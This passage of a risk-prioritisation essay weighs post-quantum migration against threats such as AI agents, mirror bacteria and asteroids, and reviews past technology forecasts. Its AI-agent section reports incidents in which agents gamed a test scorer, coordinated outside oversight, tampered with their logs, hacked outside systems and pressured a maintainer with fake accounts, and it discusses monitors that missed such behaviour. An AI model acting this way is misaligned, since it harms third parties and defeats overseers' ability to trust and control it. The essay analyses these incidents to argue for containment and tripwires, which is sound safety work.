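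The clearest case in that system is the packets of personal data that enrollment centers send when they register someone. The packets must stay secret for 50 years, and Shaw assumes that RSA protects them in transit. Ordinary theft costs $10,000 a year and quantum exposure about $800,000, so counting quantum exposure moves the packets from sixth place to first. In 4,000 random variations of the inputs, they ranked in the top two 55% of the time, but never when Shaw counted only ordinary theft.

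In the banking system, adding the quantum threat did not change the ranking of assets, even though the quantum part for off-site backups was more than twice the ordinary part, $232,000 against $100,000. In the medical system, off-site backups moved from eighth place to fourth, but that depends on assumptions nobody can settle. The backups outrank the link between the application and its database only if the median arrival date is before about 2039 or the discount rate is below 0.7%.

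Shaw also measured which inputs caused most of the uncertainty in the quantum part for one key asset in each system. The asset's value and turnover together explained 73 to 91% of it, and the CRQC's arrival date explained 3 to 17%. For data that must stay secret for 30 to 50 years, the CRQC almost certainly arrives in time on either curve, so the exact year hardly matters. A committee would do better to find out how much sensitive data its institution sends and what a leak would cost than to debate the date.

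However, these percentages depend on how widely Shaw let each input vary. Turnover could be three times higher or lower than the central figure, while the arrival date could only switch between two curves from the same 26 experts. Someone who shares Gutmann's doubts about quantum computing would want a much wider range for the date, which would then account for a larger percentage.

### How far to trust the prices

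One analyst, helped by a language model, filled in every register for the four systems without data from any organization, and nobody has checked the resulting scores against actual losses. Shaw rates turnover as the weakest input. An earlier draft overstated the losses on two of the identity system's data flows roughly tenfold. After the correction, the enrollment packets still came first, but another asset now ranks above them at discount rates of 5% or more.

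The estimated rate of ordinary theft is also weakly supported. Shaw bases it partly on a 2018 survey in which companies had a 28% chance of another breach within two years, but every company in that survey had already suffered one.

A more serious problem for most companies is that the model assumes somebody records everything they can and later decrypts it. The hospital group may not attract that much interest. If the chance of its files being both recorded and later decrypted is below about 10%, the bookings cost more per year of delay and go back to first place. No one has published an estimate of that chance for a hospital.

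Filling two other gaps in the model would raise the quantum figures. First, the estimate covers only data sent today, but if a migration takes five years, delaying it by a year exposes the data sent during the extra year at the end. On the slower curve, data that must stay secret for one year has about a 3% chance of exposure if sent five years from now, compared with 0.4% if sent today. Second, the model counts only losses of secrecy, so it leaves out the harm from forged signatures. The curve, like the survey, also excludes attacks by ordinary computers.

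The model is still better than a score without units, mainly because a reader can see which assumption to challenge. I would not give a board the $4.2 million figure without the 10% beside it.

### A simpler score for banks

Most institutions will not calculate integrals. Europol's *Prioritising post-quantum cryptography migration activities in financial services* (2026), which specialists from banks, insurers and industry bodies wrote with Mosca among them, offers a method that fits on one page. For each use of public-key cryptography, a bank gives three marks from 1 to 3:

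| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf life of the data | Under 2 years | 2–5 years | Over 5 years |
| Exposure | Only on the bank's own infrastructure | Limited to specific third parties | Public or easily leaked |
| Severity | Reputational harm at most | Relevant business impact | Severe disruption |

The average, rounded to a whole number, is the quantum risk score. The bank scores migration time the same way, based on the availability of a solution, the cost and effort of installing it, and the dependence on outside parties. A grid combines the two scores into a high, medium or low priority, so nobody has to guess when a CRQC will arrive.

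One of the two cases Europol works through is offline card payments. Card terminals can approve some payments offline by checking a public-key signature, so a criminal who broke a card issuer's key could produce fake cards. The specialists score shelf life 3, exposure 3 and severity 1, since banks could force many of these payments online, and the average rounds to 2. Migration time scores 3 on every factor, because merchants replace terminals only every five to seven years and the card industry's standards body, EMVCo, had not announced a plan for post-quantum cryptography. Together, these scores make the case a high priority.

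A bank's public website scores 3, 2 and 2 for the secrecy of customers' data, which also rounds to 2. The website's migration time scores 1 throughout. Most browsers have supported a post-quantum option since November 2024, and five of the ten largest websites already used it. The website therefore gets a medium priority, below the terminals, even though a bank can fix the website this year and can do little more than plan for the terminals. "High priority" in this scheme means that planning should start early, not that the bank should spend money there first.

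The rounding loses a lot of information. If the hospital group gives both its streams the website's marks for exposure and severity, the files total 7 and the bookings total 5, but both averages round to 2. The two streams receive the same score even though their quantum cost of delay differs by a factor of more than 100. Data that must stay secret for six years also shares the top band with data that must stay secret for fifty. Shaw found a stranger fault in QARS, a 2025 academic scoring scheme, which can give data already protected by ML-KEM a score of 0.67 out of 1.

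A bank also cannot use Europol's grid to compare a migration with an ordinary flaw, because the grid has no place for ordinary attacks. The grid works well as a way to get a bank to list its uses of cryptography and ask its suppliers for dates, and Europol values this exercise above the scores. Europol also recommends work that is useful whatever happens with quantum computers, such as automating the renewal of website certificates and removing keys that programmers have written into code. Taking these steps now gives up almost no option value, so there is little reason to postpone them.

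### When the replacement is the weak part

An institution that moves early may pick a replacement that fails. This nearly happened with SIKE, a key-agreement method with unusually small keys. In July 2022, NIST kept SIKE in its competition for a further round. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary computer, although the idea behind SIKE had been public since 2011.

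Anyone who had relied on SIKE alone would have been worse off than with the old encryption, because an eavesdropper could have read their recorded traffic without waiting for a quantum computer. Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web connections in 2019, but they paired it with an elliptic-curve key exchange. An attacker would have had to break both, so the 2022 attack on SIKE did not expose that traffic.

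The finished standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA rest on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their security depends on how hard it is to solve certain problems about finding points in these grids. In 2026 several papers made those problems look somewhat easier. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, found a faster method for lattices without special structure, but noted that it does not directly apply to ML-KEM. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, published a derivation that ChatGPT wrote under Smart's prompting. It covers some structured lattices and builds on the recent refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard some problems are. Smart does not claim a practical attack.

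Anthropic's result in November worried cryptographers more because it concerns the structured kind of lattice that the NIST standards use. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, describes it in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) as a quantum attack in which the number of operations grows much more slowly than expected as one dimension of the lattice grows. The standards fix that dimension at 256 and increase security in another way. CIRG found that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions in use, vastly more than older attacks that are already impractical.

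An attack can be faster in this sense and still be useless. If one method takes 2^n steps and another takes n × 2^1000, the second is faster only for n above about 1,010. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) describes running times longer than the life of the galaxy. But CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, and nobody knows whether the improvements will extend to the sizes people use.

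The advice that followed was consistent. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), on the blog of the security firm Trail of Bits, told existing users of the lattice standards to change nothing for now, because a mistake made while hurriedly switching keys was the greater danger. CIRG recommended continuing the transition, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. Days later, after the NSA's warning about today's encryption, NIST called on organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their migration, starting with high-risk and critical systems, and Cloudflare (2026) moved its completion date from 2029 to 2027.

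Hybrid encryption makes this advice easier to follow. The version in most browsers, X25519MLKEM768, combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM. To check whether the hybrid is worth having even if ML-KEM might be broken, the hospital group can assume that ML-KEM has a one-in-three chance of failing within fifteen years, a deliberately pessimistic figure. A file sent today under the old encryption has a 51% chance of exposure. Under the hybrid, the chance is about 17% if the two halves fail independently, and at most 33% if they don't.

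The two halves of a hybrid may well not fail independently. In late October, researchers in Bochum published a faster way to attack elliptic curves with ordinary computers, kjfriedo reported in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* on the Czech site Root.cz. The method followed from the same refutation that Smart's lattice derivation used. One advance in mathematics can therefore weaken both halves, and AI systems are now producing such advances quickly. The elliptic-curve half also doesn't protect against a quantum computer, so only ML-KEM protects against the threat that the migration was meant to address. CIRG encourages hybrids whose parts rest on different mathematics, and it urges NIST to standardize more kinds of public-key system even if they are less efficient.

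The remaining cost of moving early is that the group may have to move twice. If the group thinks there is a 20% chance that it will have to replace the new equipment within three years, the expected cost of replacement is $600,000. That is another reason to wait on the bookings, where three years of delay costs only about $290,000 in quantum risk, but for the files the same delay costs more than $12 million. The group should switch the files now and buy equipment whose algorithms it can change by a software update, which is what CIRG means by designing systems so that individual schemes can be replaced quickly. A device with its signature key fixed in hardware can't be updated this way, so SLH-DSA, which does not depend on lattices, looks like the safer choice there.

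## Does the same argument justify early action on AI agents and other threats?

The hospital group can justify switching its patient files now, although nobody can tell it when a codebreaking quantum computer will arrive. Four features of the harvesting threat make this possible:

1. Harm builds up before the trigger date. An eavesdropper can record more files every day until the group switches.
2. Nobody can undo the harm, since the group can't recall a recorded file.
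3. A remedy exists but takes most institutions years to install.
4. The remedy is worth having across a wide range of dates. The group's switch pays for itself whether the machine arrives in three years or in fourteen.

A threat that fails one of these conditions may still deserve money, but on a different schedule. If no harm builds up in advance, a committee loses little by waiting until the last date that leaves time to finish the remedy, provided it can tell when that is. If it can repair the damage, it should compare the price of prevention with the price of repair. If no remedy is known, it should fund research first. If a remedy is useful only when the threat arrives in a particular decade, the committee needs a forecast accurate enough to identify that decade.

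The table applies the conditions to six threats, including mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that scientists might build from mirror images of life's molecules. Several entries are judgments that a reasonable committee could dispute.

| Threat | Does harm build up in advance? | Can anyone undo it? | Does a slow remedy exist? | Is the remedy worth having whatever the date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
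| Recording of long-lived secrets | Yes, with every message | No | Yes, post-quantum encryption | Yes, for any date within the secrecy period |
| AI agents | Harm has begun, and exposure grows | Mostly, at a price | The best remedies are quick | Yes, because the threat is already here |
| More capable AI | Disputed | Perhaps not | Only in part | Testing is, but heavy restrictions depend on the date |
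| Mirror bacteria | No, but know-how does | No, once they spread | Yes, an agreement not to make them | Yes, if it comes before the first organism |
| Asteroid impact | No | No | Yes, finding and deflecting the asteroid | Searching is, but deflection needs a target |
| Severe solar storm | No | Mostly | Yes, stronger grids and spare equipment | Yes, if the yearly rate justifies the cost |

### AI agents have already arrived

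A committee can decide whether AI agents belong on its register without a forecast if it knows whether agents are gaining abilities faster than their owners are gaining control over them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in June that agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks. An agent working on such a task may take thousands of steps between human checks.

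The fullest outside account of the Hugging Face break-in is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On July 8, OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on a test of whether they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal repository, and one agent began leaving messages there for others. Many of the agents that joined in had accidentally impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The attack on Hugging Face began three days after the first message, and about 700 agents took part, mostly to learn how the scorer worked.

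Agents also researched how to alter the records of their own actions. METR found small-scale tampering in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The figure is approximate because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A bank that plans to supervise its agents by reading their logs afterward has to allow for the possibility that an agent has edited them.

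Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which its models got into outside systems during security tests. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic had no warning from its pre-release tests of misbehavior this serious. The company didn't find one of the four incidents, from January 2026, until August because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. It then searched about 481 million and found no other case as serious.

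The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, after deliberately giving Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the test in simulation, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, so customers probably can't solve the problem by changing supplier.

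These incidents all happened in security tests, where the models had instructions to hack something and Anthropic and the Institute had switched off the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, and a hospital can't use an attack by 700 agents to predict what its appointment-booking agent will do. The incidents are better evidence of how well owners can contain their agents. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies best equipped to do this, but both wrongly thought they had succeeded, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice the earliest case.

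### What builds up while a company waits

Delay in restricting AI agents' access lets permissions accumulate. Suppose a bank sets up 40 agents a year, and an engineer needs half a day to restrict each agent's access during setup. Two years later the same job takes five days, because other software relies on that access and the engineer has to find out what would break. Each year's delay then adds 180 days of engineering work. These figures are invented, but the bank could replace them with its own by timing a few such jobs. Nobody can measure when a CRQC will arrive in a similar way.

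Delay also makes a bank more dependent on its AI agents. Once the staff who used to reconcile the accounts have left, the bank can't switch off the agent that replaced them without stopping the work. If agents have also written much of the bank's software and no person has reviewed it, the bank may not know what it would have to check. This part of the argument is plausible but has not been measured.

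Most of the buildup from using AI agents is reversible. A bank can revoke a permission in minutes. It can also hire people again and review old software, though both may be expensive. The main exception is leaked customer records, which, like harvested files, cannot be taken back. So the harvesting argument applies only weakly to agents, and it is less necessary because the harm is already happening and some of the remedies are quick.

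Isolation seems the safeguard most likely to work. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But OpenAI had also meant to isolate its agents, so a company should try to break its own isolation before relying on it. The Institute says an evaluation environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, and a bank could sensibly apply the same standard to live accounts.

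Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have stopped the three incidents it has studied in depth. Its new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably catch this kind of behavior. The filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents, and the filters in its coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. These results come from the company that sells the models and cover only incidents it already knew about, so the monitors may miss new attacks.

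Training has helped less. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Those rates are too high to trust the models with sensitive access, but the test was designed to tempt them, so it is weak evidence of how they behave in routine work.

If companies rank fixes by dividing yearly harm by the time each fix takes, restricting access and separating test systems from live ones should come near the top of most lists. Better monitoring and better training take longer, and few companies can do much about training except ask their suppliers for results.

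### More capable AI and the tripwire

Other worries concern systems that don't exist yet, such as one that could run large attacks unaided or resist every attempt to shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report (2025)* says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI can advance so quickly that they have to weigh its risks before much scientific evidence is available. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), says that officials who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

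Mosca's inequality addresses a similar problem but assumes that a finished remedy is available, and no remedy for advanced AI is as complete as ML-KEM. Bengio and colleagues call the field's risk management immature and note that no established mechanism exists for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

It is also less clear whether harm builds up in advance. Some developers publish models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies. If a published model turned out to be more dangerous than its tests had shown, every copy could be misused once somebody worked out how, much like a recorded message that is later decrypted. But the hospital knows that its files are sensitive, whereas most published models may never prove dangerous.

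Some developers have responded with if-then commitments, which depend on test results instead of a forecast date. The developer chooses a test for a dangerous ability and promises that if a model scores above a set level, specific safeguards will be in place before the model's release. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and several developers' frameworks contain such commitments.

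Someone who expects a dangerous ability in two years and someone who expects it in twenty can agree on the same tripwire, a test result that commits a developer to adding safeguards. If the ability never comes, the developer has spent little beyond the cost of testing. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out from their tests that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Acting when a danger can't be ruled out is more cautious than waiting for proof, and it brings safeguards in sooner.

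How early the tripwire has to trip depends on how long the safeguard takes to build, which corresponds to the migration time in Mosca's inequality. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on a test, the best models gain three points a month, the developer tests every four months, and the safeguard takes eight months to build. In the worst case, a model crosses the tripwire just after a test, so the developer finds out four months later and finishes the safeguard eight months after that. Models gain 36 points in those 12 months, so the tripwire has to be at 44 or below. If models gain six points a month, it has to be at 8 or below, so the developer might as well start building the safeguard today.

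So a tripwire still needs a forecast, but only of how fast ability will grow over the next year or so, and even that is hard. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. METR's June finding was about tasks of several weeks, but it measured some successes rather than reliable completion, so the two results can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Still, a tripwire that seemed far off in February may have seemed close by June.

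The main objection is that tripwires may fire too late. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. If the test understates ability by ten points, the tripwire in the example has to be lowered by another ten. Tripwires also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's models misbehaved in a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, a situation in which Anthropic had never tested a model before.

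The 2026 incidents raise a further difficulty because the harm happened during the tests. A commitment that applies at release can't help when the model breaks out while the developer is still measuring it. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal view by one of METR's investigators in Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one. That may be too gloomy, since the attack did lead to outside investigations and public reports. But three days passed between the first message and the attack, which leaves little time for anyone who hopes to start preparing after a warning.

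These are good reasons to set wires low and to contain a model before testing it, but weaker reasons to abandon wires, because the alternatives are to act on a guessed date or to wait for harm. The 2025 report also mentions approaches that require a developer to provide evidence of safety before release, which puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer. Such a rule can still fail if the model recognized the test that produced the evidence. As a partial correction, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behavior as important evidence of failure even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

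A company that only uses AI can set its own tripwires. For example, a bank could decide in advance that if an agent exceeds its permissions even once, it loses the ability to change records until a person has reviewed the case. The bank could do this without a view on when more capable AI will arrive.

### Mirror bacteria, where the first mistake may be final

Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution can't produce one because it would have to flip every molecule at once, but a laboratory eventually might. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against trying. Some had spent years working toward it, according to Think Global Health, which published an account by two of them.

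Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain the danger in *Confronting risks of mirror life*. Immune defenses recognize invaders largely by molecular shape. In experiments, mirror proteins resist the cutting that helps alert the immune system and don't reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium that got through a scratch might therefore multiply unchecked. Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it. It would struggle to digest many natural nutrients, but common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and so could their mirror versions. The scientists acknowledge that their analysis is uncertain, but they can't rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

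Mirror bacteria don't exist yet, so no harm is building up from them. But the knowledge needed to make them is growing, partly through research that nobody wants to stop. Chemists can already make large mirror proteins and long stretches of mirror DNA or RNA, and other groups are trying to assemble ordinary cells from nonliving parts. Once somebody can build an ordinary bacterium that way, the same method should work with mirror parts. Adamala and colleagues thought in 2024 that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and Glickstein estimates 10 to 30 years in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026).

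The case for acting so far ahead depends on how little a ban would disrupt now. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is actively pursuing mirror bacteria. A ban today would close no factories and end few careers, while a ban in fifteen years might affect companies with investors and patients waiting for treatments. Adamala and colleagues argue that few benefits would be lost, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without the organism. They would allow that research and most work on synthetic cells, but bar work that aims at a mirror organism and the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

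Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, conclude that prevention has to come before the first organism exists, because the first successful experiment may produce something nobody can contain. They expect little from governance that adapts as the science develops, because there are few reliable early warnings. The ban on complete mirror genomes is still in effect a tripwire, but it is set several steps before the danger. The U.S. National Academies held a workshop that discussed governing such milestones.

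The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a meeting where more than 125 people, most of them online, discussed how governance could develop alongside the science instead of whether the work should ever happen. That approach is sensible for most technologies, because regulators learn from small accidents. The disagreement is over whether an accident with mirror bacteria could stay small. If Adamala and colleagues are right about immunity and spread, it couldn't, and nothing regulators learned afterward would help.

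A hospital that switches its files to new encryption is safer whatever other hospitals do, but a country that gives up mirror bacteria is safe only if everyone else does too. Kalra and colleagues expect that some scientists may go ahead because they reject the warnings or think they can control the organism. They note that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, which seems to conflict with the belief that nobody is pursuing one. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that prevention is proving harder than one might expect. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to work with China and to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects others of trying. They advise starting on laws and treaties now because these take years. Most company risk committees can leave this work to governments, research funders and the firms that sell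 mirror DNA components.

### Asteroids and solar storms

Natural hazards make a useful comparison because scientists can sometimes calculate the date. In February 2025, astronomers put the chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in December 2032 at about 3%. Within about a week, inexpensive further observations had cut it to almost zero, so no committee had to argue about expert opinion.

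A way to deflect asteroids exists, at least in outline. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. The effect of delay is unusually easy to calculate. A push along an asteroid's path shifts its later position by roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time that passes. A push of one centimeter per second ten years before impact moves it about 9,500 kilometers, more than the Earth's radius of 6,400. The same push one year before impact moves it about 950 kilometers, and the asteroid still hits. After a nine-year delay, moving the asteroid as far would take a push ten times as strong.

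That is a strong reason to search early, but it doesn't justify building a deflecting spacecraft for every asteroid. When NASA committed in 2022 to an asteroid-hunting space telescope, at a cost of about $1.2 billion, astronomers had found fewer than half of the nearby asteroids wider than 140 meters. The telescope is worth having whether the next impact is in 2040 or 4040, because searching provides years of warning. The spending also has a natural end, since little work remains once a survey has found nearly all of these asteroids.

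Researchers can estimate how often severe solar storms occur, but not when the next one will come. One blacked out Quebec for about nine hours in 1989, and a much larger one struck in 1859. Pete Riley (2012) estimated a 12% chance per decade of another on the 1859 scale, while David Moriña and colleagues (2019) put it at under 2%. If such a storm would cost a grid operator $1 billion, the expected cost of a year without protection is about $13 million on Riley's estimate and at most about $2 million on Moriña's. The operator can compare those sums directly with the cost of ordinary failures. The expected cost of delay is the same each year, and there is no deadline for acting.

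### Can any large enough loss claim priority?

A skeptical committee member might object that this reasoning has no limit. Suppose someone describes a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, and gives it a one in 100,000 chance of happening. The expected loss is $1 billion, more than that of almost any other risk on a company's register. At one in ten million, the expected loss is $10 million. No evidence favors one probability over the other, so the ranking depends on a made-up number. If the committee insists on a lower probability, the advocate can always restore the total by describing a larger disaster. Philosophers call an extreme version of this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed thief gets Pascal's wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

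Refusing to consider large, unlikely losses would be a poor answer, since it would also have ruled out the asteroid search. A committee would do better to require, before it gives any weight to the size of the loss, that the advocate supply a mechanism, a limit on the cost, and a test that would end the spending.

A mechanism is a chain of steps that other people can check one at a time. Shor's algorithm provides one for quantum cryptanalysis, and skeptics dispute a specific point, whether engineers can build the machine. The threat from mirror bacteria also has a mechanism, and immunologists can test parts of it. For years, the worry that an AI system will escape control rested mostly on arguments. Since 2026, people have observed some of the steps, such as agents coordinating without permission and altering their records, but the step from there to a worldwide disaster remains conjecture.

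Limiting what an institution gives up for a precaution keeps it from spending its whole budget on an imagined loss. Protecting the hospital's files costs $3 million, with perhaps a second purchase later. Avoiding the risk from mirror bacteria means giving up a line of research with few foreseeable benefits. The burden of testing AI models is also limited, but that of an indefinite halt to developing them is not, so proposing a halt requires much stronger evidence than proposing a test.

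The hardest requirement to meet is a test for when to end the restriction. Adamala and colleagues would drop their objection if compelling evidence showed that mirror life posed no extraordinary danger, and the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes the proposed moratorium the same way. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how mirror molecules interact with the immune system, which doesn't require a living mirror organism. If immune systems turned out to handle those molecules well, the case for the ban would weaken. But tests on molecules may never settle how a whole bacterium would behave, and nobody should make one to find out, so the ban could last indefinitely. That is tolerable because little would be lost. An ending test for advanced AI is harder still, because even if one model passes every test, we learn little about its successor.

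A committee that made these demands at the start of 2026 would have mistakenly dismissed the AI threat to encryption. An institution could limit such mistakes by setting aside a small fixed sum, perhaps 2% of its budget, to find out whether vague worries have a mechanism behind them. That sum should stay the same however large the imagined loss.

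## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Cost-of-delay estimates and AI tripwires both contain forecasts, and the only test of such forecasts discussed so far is whether experts agree on them. Researchers have also tested technology forecasts more directly, by collecting predictions from old books and reports and checking them against what happened.

### Old forecasts, scored

The most famous long-range technology forecast is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. It lists one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities rate each forecast on a five-point scale: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (short for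 "What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

About 45% of the hundred forecasts passed. The experts liked the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business and satellite broadcasts to the home. They were least impressed by those of human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, and no other field reached 50%. Albright's explanation is that computing had already been getting cheaper and more capable for years by 1967, so a forecaster only had to expect the trend to continue. The forecasts cover nine fields, about eleven each on average, so the 80% figure is based on a small number of forecasts.

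The grant maker Open Philanthropy paid for a larger study to learn how far to trust long-range forecasts when choosing causes to fund. It picked 17 documents, and the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology set out to check at least 400 forecasts of ten years or more. One document only quoted other people's forecasts, but the other 16 yielded 761 usable ones, on population, energy and the economy as well as technology. The analysts could establish the outcome of 435. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) counts a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeds if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

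By that test, 37% of the technology forecasts succeeded. Forecasters who extended a measured trend did best, at 48% across all subjects, and those who relied on expert opinion did worst, at 16%. The expert figure is weak evidence against planning around expert surveys, because all but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single RAND Corporation report of 1964, and some of those were odd. For example, the RAND panel expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dated from 1942.

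Mullins concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would succeed about 21% of the time, but the results don't support this for expert opinion. After the analysts removed extreme cases, the experts succeeded 17% of the time, and the statistical test showed only that they were not clearly worse than the guess.

The study also found that forecasts looking more than twenty years ahead did as well as ten-year ones. This is partly because the scoring rule allows three years of error on a ten-year forecast and nine on a thirty-year one. An earlier study by the same group (Fye et al., 2013) applied the same rule to technology forecasts alone and found much lower success rates of 38 to 39% up to ten years ahead and 14% beyond that.

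Kott and Perconti (2018) report far more favorable results in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about land warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each statement they felt qualified to judge from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65, which is consistent with Albright's finding about computers.

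There are reasons to discount the 0.76. The authors and judges all worked for the US Army, and the judging took place about two years before the forecasts' target date. The authors dropped statements too vague to score. The sources also contradicted one another. One expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another expected no such guns on aircraft or ground vehicles, so a miss for one was likely to be a hit for the other.

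| Study | What it scored | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 technical innovations | 33 | Experts' average rating was "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts | 11 or more | Event came within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
| Mullins | 128 technology forecasts | 10 or more | Event came within 30% of the forecast's length | 37% |
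| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts | 20–30 | A tested, marketed or fielded version existed by 2020 | 76% |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from the fourth column. Suppose somebody in 1995 forecast a new weapon for 2020, and an army fielded it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would score that forecast as right, because the weapon existed by 2020. The 30% rule would score it as wrong, because the weapon arrived before the window of mid-2012 to mid-2027. The first method can be good enough for a research manager choosing what to fund. But somebody who had planned to finish a defense against the weapon in 2019 would have been exposed for fourteen years.

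### What the old forecasters left out

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the Bryce study, reviewed this literature for Open Philanthropy and thought that surprisingly little could be learned from it. One reason is that some forecasts are worded too vaguely to check. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 can be checked against the right statistics. A 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is harder to check, because it didn't specify how often a weather forecast must be right to count as reliable.

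Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so their calibration can't be checked. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence and badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. The usual measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

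Kahn and Wiener came closer than most to giving numerical probabilities. They wrote that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates behind their list, and they called a second list of less likely innovations even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that this implies probabilities of up to 83% for the second list, so those for the first must have been higher. If they meant 90% for each of the 100 innovations on the first list, and 45 came true, their Brier score is 0.45. Assigning 50% to every item would have scored much better. Muehlhauser allows that they may have meant something looser, but even then they were overconfident.

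Nobody knows how hard the forecasts were, either. A forecaster can always be right by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. To judge Kahn and Wiener, one would want to know what ordinary educated people would have said about the same hundred items in 1967, but nobody asked them. The 21% guess in the Bryce study is a later attempt to fill this gap, but Muehlhauser doesn't find it convincing. He adds that hardly any of the old forecasters expected anyone to check their predictions, so they had little reason to be careful.

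The psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting studies avoid most of these faults by using precise questions, stated probabilities and scores. But the forecasts in his best-known project mostly looked one to six months ahead, and those in an earlier project, whose results he published in 2005, mostly looked no more than five years ahead.

### Karnofsky's "fine" and Luu's 7%

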